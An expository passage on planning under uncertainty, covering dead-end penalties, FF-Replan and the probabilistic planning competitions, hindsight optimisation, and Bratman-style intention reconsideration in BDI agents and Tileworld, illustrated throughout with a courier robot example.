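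Fairness can also lead a planner to a foolish plan. In another of Camacho and McIlraith's examples, block A is on top of block B, and a robot has to get A onto the table. The robot sometimes drops a block on the table when picking it up. One strong cyclic plan is to keep picking up A and putting it back on B until the robot drops it. If the robot stops dropping blocks, this plan will never finish. A better plan is to pick up A and put it on the table, which succeeds whether or not the robot drops it.

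### Dead ends and the price of giving up

A courier facing a rusted latch is stuck only because of its policy, since it could still use the back gate. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) formally defines a state as a dead end for a particular policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and as a dead end outright if no policy has any chance.

The Bellman equation fails when there are true dead ends, because costs stop accumulating only at the goal. An agent in a dead end never reaches the goal, so its total cost is infinite, and even a small chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. If one route has a one in a thousand chance of tipping the courier into the river and another has a nine in ten chance, both have an infinite expected cost, and the equation gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

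Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, set out two remedies. The first is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and to use cost only to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed. Their example is a Mount Everest expedition in which they suppose the climbers place infinite value on their own lives. When the method compares costs, it counts only the attempts that reach the goal. A later variant, which *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes, also counts the cost of failed attempts up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

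This remedy puts no limit on the resources an agent will use for a slightly better chance of success. The agent would use a million units to raise its probability of success from 0.990 to 0.991. The remedy also treats all failures as equally bad. If the goal is only to reach the summit, climbers who turn back for good have failed just as badly as climbers who die. If the climbers care about coming home, the goal has to include that.

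The second remedy is to charge a finite penalty, D, for failure. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A normal flight with a connection is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a rational person takes the normal flight.

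Charging D only when the agent enters a dead end turns out not to work well. Suppose an action reaches the goal with a small probability ε, otherwise leads to a dead end, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of taking it is:

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

A state where this is the only action would then be worse than a dead end, even though the goal is still reachable from it. Increasing D does not help, since the difference is always ε. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and stop in any state, so that the Bellman equation becomes:

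J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }

This is the same as adding one more action, giving up, which costs D and ends the task, so the usual algorithms work again.

The size of D determines how hard the agent will try. If the courier's only option were the latch that costs 5 on average, it would keep trying if D were above 5 and never start if D were below 5. The penalty also affects how much risk the agent takes. In one of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, a risky action costs 1 and is equally likely to lead to the goal or a dead end, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The risky action costs 1 + 0.5D on average, so the agent should give up immediately if D is below 2, take the risky action if D is between 2 and 4, and take the safe one if D is above 4.

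| Penalty D | Best choice | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Give up at once | 0 |
| Between 2 and 4 | Take the risky action | 0.5 |
| Above 4 | Take the safe action | 1 |

With a penalty of exactly 4, the risky action, which fails half the time, and the safe action, which never fails, both have an expected cost of 3. Above 4, the agent behaves as if it were maximising its probability of success. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold like this. They know of no principled way to find it in advance, but say that a high enough penalty is usually easy to guess.

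On all 21 benchmark problems tested, most of which had unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 gave the same policies as an infinite one, and the computer found them at least ten times faster with the finite penalty. This is useful if the agent should do almost whatever it takes to succeed. For most tasks, the penalty should equal the actual cost of failure. If a failed delivery costs 15 but someone sets D at 500 for convenience, the courier will persist far too long.

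### Putting learning inside the policy

In the model so far, the courier knows what state it is in, so it learns nothing from its failures. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It has a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and its policy assigns an action to each belief. After a failure, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and the policy already has an action for the new belief.

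Suppose the courier thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the latch is merely stiff, in which case each attempt works with probability 0.4 as before, and a 0.1 chance that it has rusted solid. A policy of trying the latch forever now has an infinite expected cost, because one time in ten it never succeeds. Let b be the probability that the latch is only stiff. Another attempt costs 2 and has a probability of 0.4b of saving the 6 units it takes to go round to the back. It is worth making if:

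0.4b × 6 > 2

This is true when b is above about 0.83. The courier's belief is 0.90 when it arrives, 0.84 after one failure and 0.76 after two. Its best policy is to try the latch twice and then go to the back gate, with an expected cost of about 5.8. The courier follows the same policy throughout, though an observer might think it changed its plan after the second failure.

If the house had no back gate, the penalty for giving up would take the place of the 6 units.

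| Penalty for giving up | Attempts before giving up | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 14 | 0.90 |

Increasing the penalty from 50 to 500 adds five attempts but raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. With an infinite penalty, the courier would never stop, because the chance that the latch is only stiff would never reach zero, no matter how many attempts failed.

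Agents can also plan for hidden facts without using probabilities. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) gives an algorithm that looks for strong plans when the agent cannot observe everything, and proves that the algorithm always terminates and finds a strong plan if one exists.

### Too many contingencies

One objection to planning for every outcome is that there are too many. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) point out in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that the best policy may have to cover a large share of these states. Even finding out whether a plan exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

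*An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning*, by Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues, shows this limit on a problem intended to favour planning in advance. A car drives across a triangular map and has a 0.2 chance of a flat tyre on each move. Only some places have a spare, and the only route with a spare at every stop is the longest one. A planner that looked for strong cyclic plans before the car set off took 10 seconds on the sixth map and 78 on the seventh. From the eighth map onwards, it found no plan within the 30 minutes allowed.

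*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that uses a planetary rover as its example, calls planning for each contingency "very difficult". But it also lists the drawbacks of waiting and replanning, which include the processing power required, lost opportunities and dead ends. Replanning cannot get an agent out of a dead end, for example if it has already driven somewhere with no spare tyre.

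One reply is that a policy needs only one entry for each state, however many ways there are to reach it. In the simple model, the courier at the gate could fail any number of times and still need only one entry for being outside. It also needs entries only for states it could reach from its starting point while following the policy. Some algorithms use this to avoid examining most of the state space, although Kolobov and colleagues found that their algorithm still visited nearly every reachable state on some problems.

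Another reply is to plan for a limited number of failures. A plan with 20 steps, each of which can succeed or fail, has 1,048,576 possible outcomes, but only 211 of them contain two failures or fewer. Pineda and Zilberstein count the exceptional outcomes that have occurred and include the count in the state. Their planner allows for every outcome until the count reaches a chosen limit, then assumes that nothing else exceptional will happen. The agent replans if it reaches a state the plan does not cover.

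Camacho and McIlraith discuss a similar approach, in which the plan must reach the goal if no more than a fixed number of faults occur. Someone has to know or guess that number in advance. Both methods are sensible when failures are rare and independent, but much less so when a single cause, such as a damaged wheel, makes every step more likely to fail.

### Events with no probability

Suppose the courier pulls on the latch and the latch comes off in the courier's gripper. In the model, pulling could only open the gate or leave it shut with the latch still on. The model has no state for a gate without a latch, so the policy has no action for this situation.

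Bayes' rule cannot help either. To update its belief in a hypothesis h after an event e, the agent calculates:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

If every hypothesis gave the event a probability of zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The rule determines how far to shift belief between hypotheses that gave the event a nonzero probability, and here there are none.

Leaving out an outcome can do more harm than getting its probability wrong. If the latch works one time in ten instead of four times in ten, a courier that keeps trying will still get in eventually. But Aminof and colleagues' result implies that adding a possible outcome, however unlikely, can remove the guarantee of success. If every pull has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the latch, and the gate cannot open without it, the courier is no longer certain to get in at the front.

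The usual advice is never to give a probability of zero to anything that could happen. No designer can list everything, but the model can include a state for "anything else", with a default action such as stopping and calling the dispatcher. Kolobov and colleagues' option of giving up works similarly, because it is available in every state. The weakness of such a default is that the designer has to choose it, and estimate the penalty for using it, without knowing what will have gone wrong. For example, the agent can easily call the dispatcher about a broken latch, but not if its radio is broken.

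Some decision theorists instead give the agent a ranked list of probability distributions, known as a lexicographic probability system. If an event had zero probability under the first distribution, the agent updates the next one on the list that gave it a positive probability. The courier might have a second model in which parts of the gate can break. The agent then has instructions for some surprises that the first model doesn't cover, but an event may have zero probability in every model on the list. The agent would then have to make a new model and replan from it.

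## Planning for one outcome and replanning after surprises

An agent that can replan does not need to prepare a response to every surprise in advance. It can assume one outcome for each action, make a plan, and make another if something else happens. This takes far less computation than planning for every outcome, because each plan is a single path through the states.

In *FF-Replan* (2007), Yoon, Fern and Givan describe the best-known program that works this way. It has four steps:

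1. **Determinize.** The program replaces each uncertain action with one or more actions whose outcome is certain.
2. **Plan.** It passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, which returns a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. **Execute.** It stores each state on the planned path in a table, together with the action to take there, and follows the table.
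4. **Replan.** If it reaches a state that isn't in the table, it runs FF again from that state and adds the new plan to the table.

The table is a partial policy that grows as the agent acts. If an action fails and leaves the agent where it was, the table still contains the same action for that state, so the agent tries it again. FF-Replan does not count its attempts, so a courier using it would pull on a rusted latch forever. Yoon and colleagues suggest breaking out of such loops as a future improvement.

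### Which outcome to plan for

The first version of FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns each outcome into a separate action that the planner can choose. For example, pulling a latch becomes two actions, one that always opens the gate and one that always leaves it shut. If the plan includes the one that opens the gate, the agent pulls the latch and checks whether the gate opened.

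Both versions can go wrong at the courier's front gate, where each pull on the latch uses 2 units of charge. If the latch works four times in ten, the courier should keep trying it, even though any single pull will probably fail. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome finds no way in at the front and sends the courier round the back. If the planner can choose any outcome, it correctly sends the courier to the latch, because its plan assumes that one pull, using 2 units, will open the gate.

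If the latch works only a quarter of the time, the courier should go to the back. The likeliest-outcome planner now gets this right. The all-outcomes planner still picks the latch because it calculates that the courier will get in for 2, and it would calculate the same for a latch that worked once in a million pulls.

Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, conclude that it is better to choose which outcome to plan for by comparing the resulting policies, taking replanning into account, than by picking the most likely outcome. Picking the most likely outcome is unreliable even when planning for one outcome can work well. They treat the first version of FF-Replan as one extreme in a family of simplified models. A planner can also allow for several ordinary outcomes per action, or for a limited number of exceptional outcomes over the whole plan. In their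 experiments, either option could improve on planning for a single outcome.

The all-outcomes version can find a plan whenever some sequence of outcomes would lead to the goal, so if no plan exists, the goal is unreachable in the model and the agent should abandon it. The likeliest-outcome version can give up on a goal that the agent could easily reach. In one air-travel problem, every journey ends with a step that rarely works but that the agent can repeat as often as it likes. The likeliest-outcome version leaves out the chance that this step succeeds, so it finds no route to the goal. In Yoon and colleagues' results, the all-outcomes version solved this problem in all 30 trials and the likeliest-outcome version in none.

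### The 2004 and 2006 competitions

Most entrants in the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, used methods designed for MDPs. The winner was the version of FF-Replan that kept only the most likely outcome of each action. Each planner sent its actions one at a time to a server, which simulated the results. The planner had 15 minutes to attempt each problem 30 times, an average of 30 seconds per attempt, including planning and communication. A planner that quickly found a reasonable action therefore had an advantage over one still looking for the best policy when the time ran out.

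Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table groups the 20 problems by type and gives the number of successful trials.

| 2004 problems | Likeliest outcome only | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (9 problems) | 210 of 270 | 270 of 270 |
| Delivering boxes (5 problems) | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Sorting files | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Air travel | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
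| Driving, with a breakdown service | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Driving, without a breakdown service | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi, with risky double moves | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Fourteen of the 20 problems involved stacking ordinary blocks or delivering boxes. At worst, the agent drops a block on the table or drives to the wrong city, and it can recover from either. Both versions failed most of their trials on the problems with dead ends, which are in the bottom three rows of the table. The likeliest-outcome version cannot plan to avoid an explosion that it has deleted from the model. The all-outcomes version keeps the explosion as an option but never has a reason to choose it. No other planner in the comparison solved the exploding blocks problem even once, so planners that reasoned about probabilities did no better on it.

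Four teams entered the 2006 competition, which had nine domains, or types of problem, with 15 problems in each. The winning planner, FPG, succeeded in 54.29 per cent of its 4,050 trials (Bonet and Givan, 2006, *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*). FF-Replan was not an official entry, and Givan, who co-wrote it, also helped organise the competition. When Yoon and colleagues tested the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the 135 problems, it had the highest success rate in five domains and the second highest in the other four. Its success rate averaged about 77 per cent across the domains.

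Its routes to the goal were often long. For ordinary blocks, its successful trials took an average of 73 actions, compared with 37 for FOALP, an official entrant that solved every problem in that domain. One likely reason is that the all-outcomes version can make plans that rely on a helpful failure. Moving a block to the table usually takes two steps, but a failed attempt to pick it up drops it there in one, so a plan that relies on dropping the block looks shorter, even if the robot seldom drops anything.

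Yoon and colleagues did not think the results showed that replanning could handle uncertainty in general. They were surprised that FF-Replan succeeded in half of the 2006 trials with exploding blocks after doing badly in 2004, but found that the new problems were much easier because avoiding explosions mattered less. They were also surprised by its success rate of over 80 per cent in a driving domain with flat tyres. Many of those problems did not need a careful choice of route, and in others FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky. They suggested that future organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which it would do badly.

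### When replanning comes too late

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to define the problems for which an agent needs to consider probabilities before it acts. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". A blog post with that title, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions informally:

- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
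- Where the paths separate, the agent's choice of action affects which one it is likely to follow.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, and it could still reach the goal after either choice.

Stacking ordinary blocks fails the last condition because it has no dead ends. A problem in which every route carries the same risk of disaster also fails it, because thinking about the risk would not change what the agent should do.

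Thiébaux and Little also wrote a small example called climber, in which someone is stuck on a roof because their ladder has fallen down. They can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or they can climb down without it and risk a 0.4 chance of a fatal fall. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action, and calling for help and then using the ladder takes two. Both versions of FF-Replan would choose to climb down without the ladder, because a safe landing is both the most likely outcome and the most convenient one, but replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

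One way to improve the simplified problem is to charge more for relying on unlikely outcomes. If an outcome has probability p, the planner gives the corresponding action a cost of:

−log p

Adding these costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as planned. In climber, a safe climb has a cost of about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while calling for help has a cost of zero because it always works, so the planner now correctly chooses to call for help.

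The path most likely to go as planned may not be the best choice. Suppose one action has a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal and otherwise leads to a dead end. Another leads to one of three places with equal probability, and the agent can certainly reach the goal from all three. Each path through the second action has a probability of only a third, so a planner that picks the most likely path chooses the first action, even though the second always allows the agent to reach the goal.

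Hertle and colleagues' strong cyclic planner ran out of time on maps like Little and Thiébaux's triangle tireworld, where a car with a flat tyre and no spare can go no further. The short road runs along one side of the triangle and has no spare tyres, while the safe road follows the other two sides and has a spare at every stop.

If the short road takes m moves and each has a probability q of causing a flat, the car reaches the goal with probability:

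(1 − q)^(m − 1)

The exponent is m − 1 because a flat on the final move does not matter. Hertle and colleagues set q at 0.2, and the tyre problem in the 2004 competition used 0.15. The table shows what happens as the map grows.

| Moves on the short road | Moves on the safe road | Success on the short road, q = 0.15 | Success on the short road, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
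| 6 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The safe road always leads to the goal, however long it is. FF-Replan takes the short road on every map because neither version accounts for the risk of a flat tyre. When a tyre bursts, the all-outcomes version correctly finds that no plan exists and stops, but the car is already stranded.

The 2004 map was less regular, but the calculated success rate still matches the results. The shortest route took nine moves without collecting a spare, so the expected success rate was 0.27, or 0.23 if a flat on the final move counts as a failure. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, or 0.23. A driver who made detours to collect spares could have succeeded more than half the time.

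Even a cautious driver should sometimes take the short road. On the smallest triangle, with q at 0.2 and a tyre change counted as one move, the safe road takes 4.6 moves on average. The short road takes 1.8 on average, plus a fifth of the penalty for failure. If the penalty is between about 2 and 14 moves, the driver should risk the short road. On the map where the short road takes ten moves, it is never the best choice, whatever the penalty, so the driver should either take the safe road or stay at home.

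Little and Thiébaux's conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, but a replanner can do badly in other ways. The courier whose latch works a quarter of the time faces no dead end, but an all-outcomes planner still sends it to the front, where the average cost is 8, instead of to the back, where the cost is 6.

### Extending the plan before setting out

RFF, a planner by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, won the next competition, in 2008. It starts with the same kind of plan as FF-Replan, then looks for states outside the plan that the agent might reach by accident. It makes plans from some of those states, adds them to the policy, and repeats this until the probability of leaving the policy is below a set level. The agent then starts acting and replans only if it reaches a state the policy does not cover.

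Suppose a route has ten risky steps, each with a 0.1 chance of a surprise, and that recovering from a surprise adds no further risk. An agent with a single plan has a 0.65 chance of having to replan. If its policy covers any one surprise, the chance falls to 0.26, and if it covers any two, to 0.07. An agent that accepts a chance of up to 0.1 could stop planning once its policy covers any two surprises. Pineda and Zilberstein's method limits the number of surprises the plan covers, whereas RFF limits the probability of having to replan, so RFF can ignore two very unlikely surprises and still plan for five likely ones.

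A low probability of replanning is different from a low probability of failure. On the short road in the triangle tireworld, a planner that looks ahead can discover, before the car leaves the start, that a flat tyre leads to a dead end. This helps only if the planner then changes the route. Schmalz points out in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that neither FF-Replan nor RFF can guarantee the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. Even if one finds a policy with that chance, it cannot guarantee the lowest expected cost.

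According to the organisers' page, the uncertainty section of the 2008 International Planning Competition also included a new track for planning without probabilities, with the kind of problems that strong and strong cyclic plans address.

An agent can also replan less often by ignoring surprises that probably do not matter. *Towards probabilistic plan management* describes a system for tasks of uncertain length that decides whether to replan based on how likely the agent is to break a constraint, such as a deadline. A conflict in the current schedule does not by itself trigger replanning. The system also limits how far ahead it looks when it repairs a plan or makes a new one, because replanning a large schedule during execution can take a lot of computation.

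### Planning for sampled futures

Yoon and colleagues proposed combining FF-Replan with hindsight optimisation. Before planning, the planner randomly fixes the outcome of every action at each future step, then makes a plan for that known future. It repeats this for many sampled futures and chooses the action that most often comes first in the plans. Another version tries each possible first action in every sampled future and chooses the one with the best average result. The agent takes the chosen action, observes the new state and plans again.

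This removes much of the optimism. An all-outcomes planner can pick whichever outcome suits its plan, but here random numbers determine the outcomes. If the short road takes six moves and q is 0.2, the car gets through in only a third of the sampled futures. The safe road works in all of them, so the planner takes it. This method needs more computing time, because the planner has to solve many problems before every action.

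Hindsight optimisation is still too optimistic, because it plans for each sampled future as if the agent knew in advance what would happen. Suppose a courier can take a ferry with a 0.9 chance of success or drive to a fork with five lanes. Each lane has an independent 0.5 chance of being clear, and the courier cannot turn back after entering one. At least one lane is clear in about 97 per cent of futures, and the planner picks a clear lane whenever there is one, so it values the fork at 0.97 and sends the courier there instead of to the ferry. But the courier has to choose a lane without knowing which are clear, so its real chance of success at the fork is 0.5.

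The same error affects any problem where the best plan differs from one future to another. If V(a, f) is the value of plan a in future f, and E is the average over futures, then:

E[ maxₐ V(a, f) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ V(a, f) ]

The left side is what an agent could achieve if it knew the future before choosing a plan. The right side is what it could achieve by choosing one plan in advance. The gap between them is the value of knowing the future, and hindsight optimisation counts that value as if the agent already had this knowledge. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information. Checking the bridge through a traffic camera was worth up to 5 to the courier, but every sampled future already specifies whether the bridge is open, so in the planner's calculation the check only adds to the cost.

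Yoon and colleagues also tested policy rollout, which avoids planning with knowledge of the future. The planner simulates each possible action from the current state, then lets FF-Replan choose the remaining actions while the simulator samples their outcomes. It repeats this several times and averages the results. A prototype did much better than plain FF-Replan on the exploding blocks from 2006. Averaging reveals which actions often lead straight to a dead end, but the rest of each simulation still follows FF-Replan's choices, including the bad ones.

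### Replanning at every step

Control engineers have long used a similar method, called receding-horizon control or model predictive control, for systems such as chemical plants. The controller computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed period ahead, takes only the first, measures the result and computes a new sequence. FF-Replan, by contrast, plans all the way to the goal and keeps its plan until there is a surprise. Hindsight optimisation is closer to receding-horizon control because it replans at every step, but it uses many sampled futures, while a basic controller uses a single prediction.

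For some systems, planning for a single outcome loses nothing. Suppose a robot should end up at position 0, a random bump w moves it from its planned position x to x + w, and the penalty is the square of its distance from 0. If the bumps average zero and do not depend on what the robot does, the expected penalty is:

E[(x + w)²] = x² + E[w²]

The robot controls only x², so it should choose the same x as it would if there were no bumps. More generally, a controller that plans as if each disturbance took its average value makes optimal decisions if the system is linear, its costs are quadratic and its disturbances are independent of the controls. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. The triangle tireworld is different because the choice of road determines whether the car can recover from a flat tyre.

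A fixed horizon creates a problem that FF-Replan does not have. A courier that plans only five moves ahead may enter a lane that dead-ends after ten. Looking further ahead takes more computation, so engineers often require each short plan to end in a state from which the system can continue safely.

After FF-Replan's success, competition organisers moved to probabilistically interesting problems and later adopted a new language for describing them. Prost, the planner that won in 2011, uses Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many continuations from the current state. It draws outcomes according to their real probabilities and runs more simulations of the actions that look best. It chooses each simulated action before drawing the outcome, so with enough simulations it would value the courier's fork at 0.5. Like FF-Replan, Prost can start without a complete policy and searches again as the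 agent moves, but it considers unlikely outcomes before choosing an action.

### Guarantees for replanners

Schmalz describes an attempt to keep the speed of FF-Replan's simplified planning while guaranteeing the best policy. The method, CoGNeRe, treats a policy as a mixture of plans in the all-outcomes version of the problem. Each plan X carries an amount of flow, and the planner looks for the mixture with the lowest total cost:

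minimise Σ flow(X) × cost(X)

The total flow from the start to the goal has to be 1, so the policy must always succeed. At each uncertain action, the flow has to divide in proportion to the real probabilities. In the climber problem, any plan that relied on a safe descent would send 40 per cent of its flow to a fatal fall. None of that flow could reach the goal, so the total would be less than 1. The plan therefore has to include calling for help.

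There are usually far too many plans to list, so CoGNeRe uses a method from operations research called column generation. It starts with a few plans, finds the best mixture of them, and then solves an ordinary planning problem to find another plan that would lower the cost. It adds that plan and repeats the process. The policy is optimal when no new plan would lower the cost.

The planner can also calculate how far its current policy might be from the best one. If the policy costs 30 and adding any one plan could lower that cost by at most 4, then in a problem without cycles the best policy costs between 26 and 30. An agent could use this to decide whether to keep planning or start moving. It could also stop planning once its policy had, say, a better than 0.9 chance of success.

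In preliminary tests, CoGNeRe usually took longer than RFF to find its first useful policy but soon found better ones. Schmalz expects it to be slower than the leading optimal planners at finding the best policy. It works well only on problems where the agent never returns to the same state, because cycles can produce negative costs in the planning problems it has to solve, and the methods that can handle these are too slow for large problems. A courier retrying a latch is in a cycle, because each failure returns it to the same state. Including the courier's remaining charge in the state removes the cycle, since every attempt uses some charge. However, the planner then has a separate state for every level of charge.

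## Keeping a commitment and reconsidering it only sometimes

FF-Replan and receding-horizon controllers replan without accounting for how long planning takes. Traffic can change or a ferry can leave while an agent is working out a new plan, so the plan may be out of date by the time it is finished.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people form intentions about the future for two main reasons. The first is that they often have too little time to deliberate when they need to act, so it helps to settle some questions beforehand. The second is coordination, both with other people and with one's own later self. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so he can arrange to see an old friend that afternoon, work out how to get to the airport, and agree with his spouse on when to meet. These arrangements would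 be of little use if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday.

Intentions therefore have to resist reconsideration to some extent, even when the agent learns something new. Bratman contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that an intention is "like an interim report" on what currently seems best. Davidson sees no general reason to act on an intention if it was based on a mistaken view of the situation. Bratman agrees that some news obliges an agent to reconsider, above all the news that it cannot do what it intended. Other news, such as another reason for the plan, does not. The difficult cases are in between. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might find on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn on the way that a string quartet is also playing. They can still go to the theatre, but they might have chosen differently if they had known.

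Whether to reconsider in such a case depends on the resources that reconsidering would use. Suppose the courier is on its way to the ferry when it hears that the main road has cleared. Comparing the routes again would use 3 units of charge, and switching to the road would save 2. If the courier compared them, it should switch, because the 3 units would be gone either way. But it would end up 1 unit worse off than if it had continued to the ferry without comparing the routes. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it.

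Reconsidering an intention also tends to become more disruptive over time, because the agent fits its other plans around it. If the recipient has agreed to meet the courier at the ferry landing, a change of route affects the recipient too.

### The filter and the override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this view into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. The agent's plans are partial. It might decide to buy a book, for example, and work out later how to get to the shop and which card to pay with. Its existing plans give it specific problems to work on and rule out options that conflict with them.

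A means-end reasoner proposes options for filling in the agent's current plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's existing plans. The agent considers the options that fit, weighing them against any competitors, and normally ignores those that conflict.

The exception is the filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent will consider a conflicting option anyway. Suppose the courier has promised to be at the house by noon, and a request arrives to collect a second parcel from the depot at half past eleven. The courier cannot do both, so the filter blocks the request. But if the second parcel contains urgent medicine and the override covers medical deliveries, the courier compares the two jobs. The override only triggers this comparison, so the courier may still decide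 to keep its promise.

When an option conflicts with the agent's plans, there are four possibilities.

| Does the override let the option through? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent changes its plan, and benefits if the improvement is worth more than the deliberation cost |
| Yes | No | The agent spends time deliberating and keeps its plan |
| No | No | The agent saves the time |
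| No | Yes | The agent misses a better option, but may still come out ahead if the improvement was small |

If the override is too sensitive, the agent deliberates too much, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent stays committed to plans that have gone badly wrong. Bratman and colleagues leave the right setting to the designer, since it depends on the environment. They insist that the filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or it would be pointless. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A filter this simple will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan or block one that does not.

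If the agent comes to believe that a plan will not work, it has to give the plan up. If the plan was a means to something the agent still intends, the larger plan now has a gap, and the means-end reasoner looks for another way to fill it. For example, a courier that drops its plan to use the bridge still intends to deliver the parcel, so it considers the ferry. If the plan did not serve a larger intention, the agent may wait for another opportunity to satisfy the same desire.

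### When an agent drops an intention

The IRMA design belongs to a family of belief-desire-intention systems, or BDI systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three attitudes as representing what the agent knows, what motivates it and what it has decided. They distinguish three strategies for keeping a commitment:

- A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. It rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with the intention.
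- A **single-minded** agent also drops an intention if it comes to believe that it cannot achieve it.
- An **open-minded** agent drops an intention for either of those reasons, or because it no longer has the goal.

Suppose the courier intends to deliver the parcel and has just failed to cross the river because the bridge is shut.

| What the courier learns next | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
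|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry is running | Takes the ferry | Takes the ferry | Takes the ferry |
| The ferry has stopped, and there is no other way across | Keeps trying to cross | Returns the parcel | Returns the parcel |
| The ferry is running, but the customer has cancelled the order | Takes the ferry | Takes the ferry | Returns the parcel |

The result also depends on what the agent is committed to. A courier with a blind commitment to the main road would still be stuck in the traffic. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) separate deciding what to achieve (deliberation) from deciding how to achieve it (means-ends reasoning). An agent could reasonably persist with the delivery while being willing to change its route.

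None of the three strategies accounts for how likely success is. If the ferry has a one in twenty chance of running, delivery is still possible, so even the open-minded courier keeps its intention as long as it still has the goal. A Bayesian courier would give up if the expected benefit of going to the landing didn't justify the trip. The strategies also don't specify how often the agent should check whether its intention is still achievable, and checking takes time.

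### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers have used a simulated world called Tileworld to study how often an agent should reconsider its commitments. Pollack and Ringuette introduced it in 1990 as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office. An agent on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes Pollack and Ringuette's filter override, which reopens deliberation if a new hole is worth at least a set number of points more than the current target.

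Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step, and with agents in between. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reconsidering. The cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

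Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran similar experiments on a 20 by 20 grid. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They varied the rate of change, which is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes, from 1 to 80. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps, so at the highest rate it lasted only 3 to 12 agent steps. They also varied the planning cost, which is the number of steps the agent must wait while it makes a plan, between 0, 1, 2 and 4.

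Slow planning hurts cautious agents most. If each plan takes four steps to make, a bold agent reaches a hole ten moves away in 14 steps. A cautious agent makes a new plan before every move, so the same journey takes it 50 steps, and the hole is much more likely to disappear before it arrives. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The bold agent's advantage in worlds that changed slowly therefore cannot have come from saving planning time. It may have wasted fewer moves, because an agent that reconsiders its target at every step can keep changing direction.

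Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* tested commitment in a more complicated Tileworld. The original gave the agent little to deliberate about, so it was hard to study the benefit of deliberating less. In the new version, the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and it scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

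The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed at every rate of change, although the difference was not enormous. For some of the rates, the table gives the t-statistic, which measures the difference between the two averages relative to the variation in the scores.

| Rate of change | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 7.00 |
| 40 | 3.16 |
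| 60 | 0.71 |

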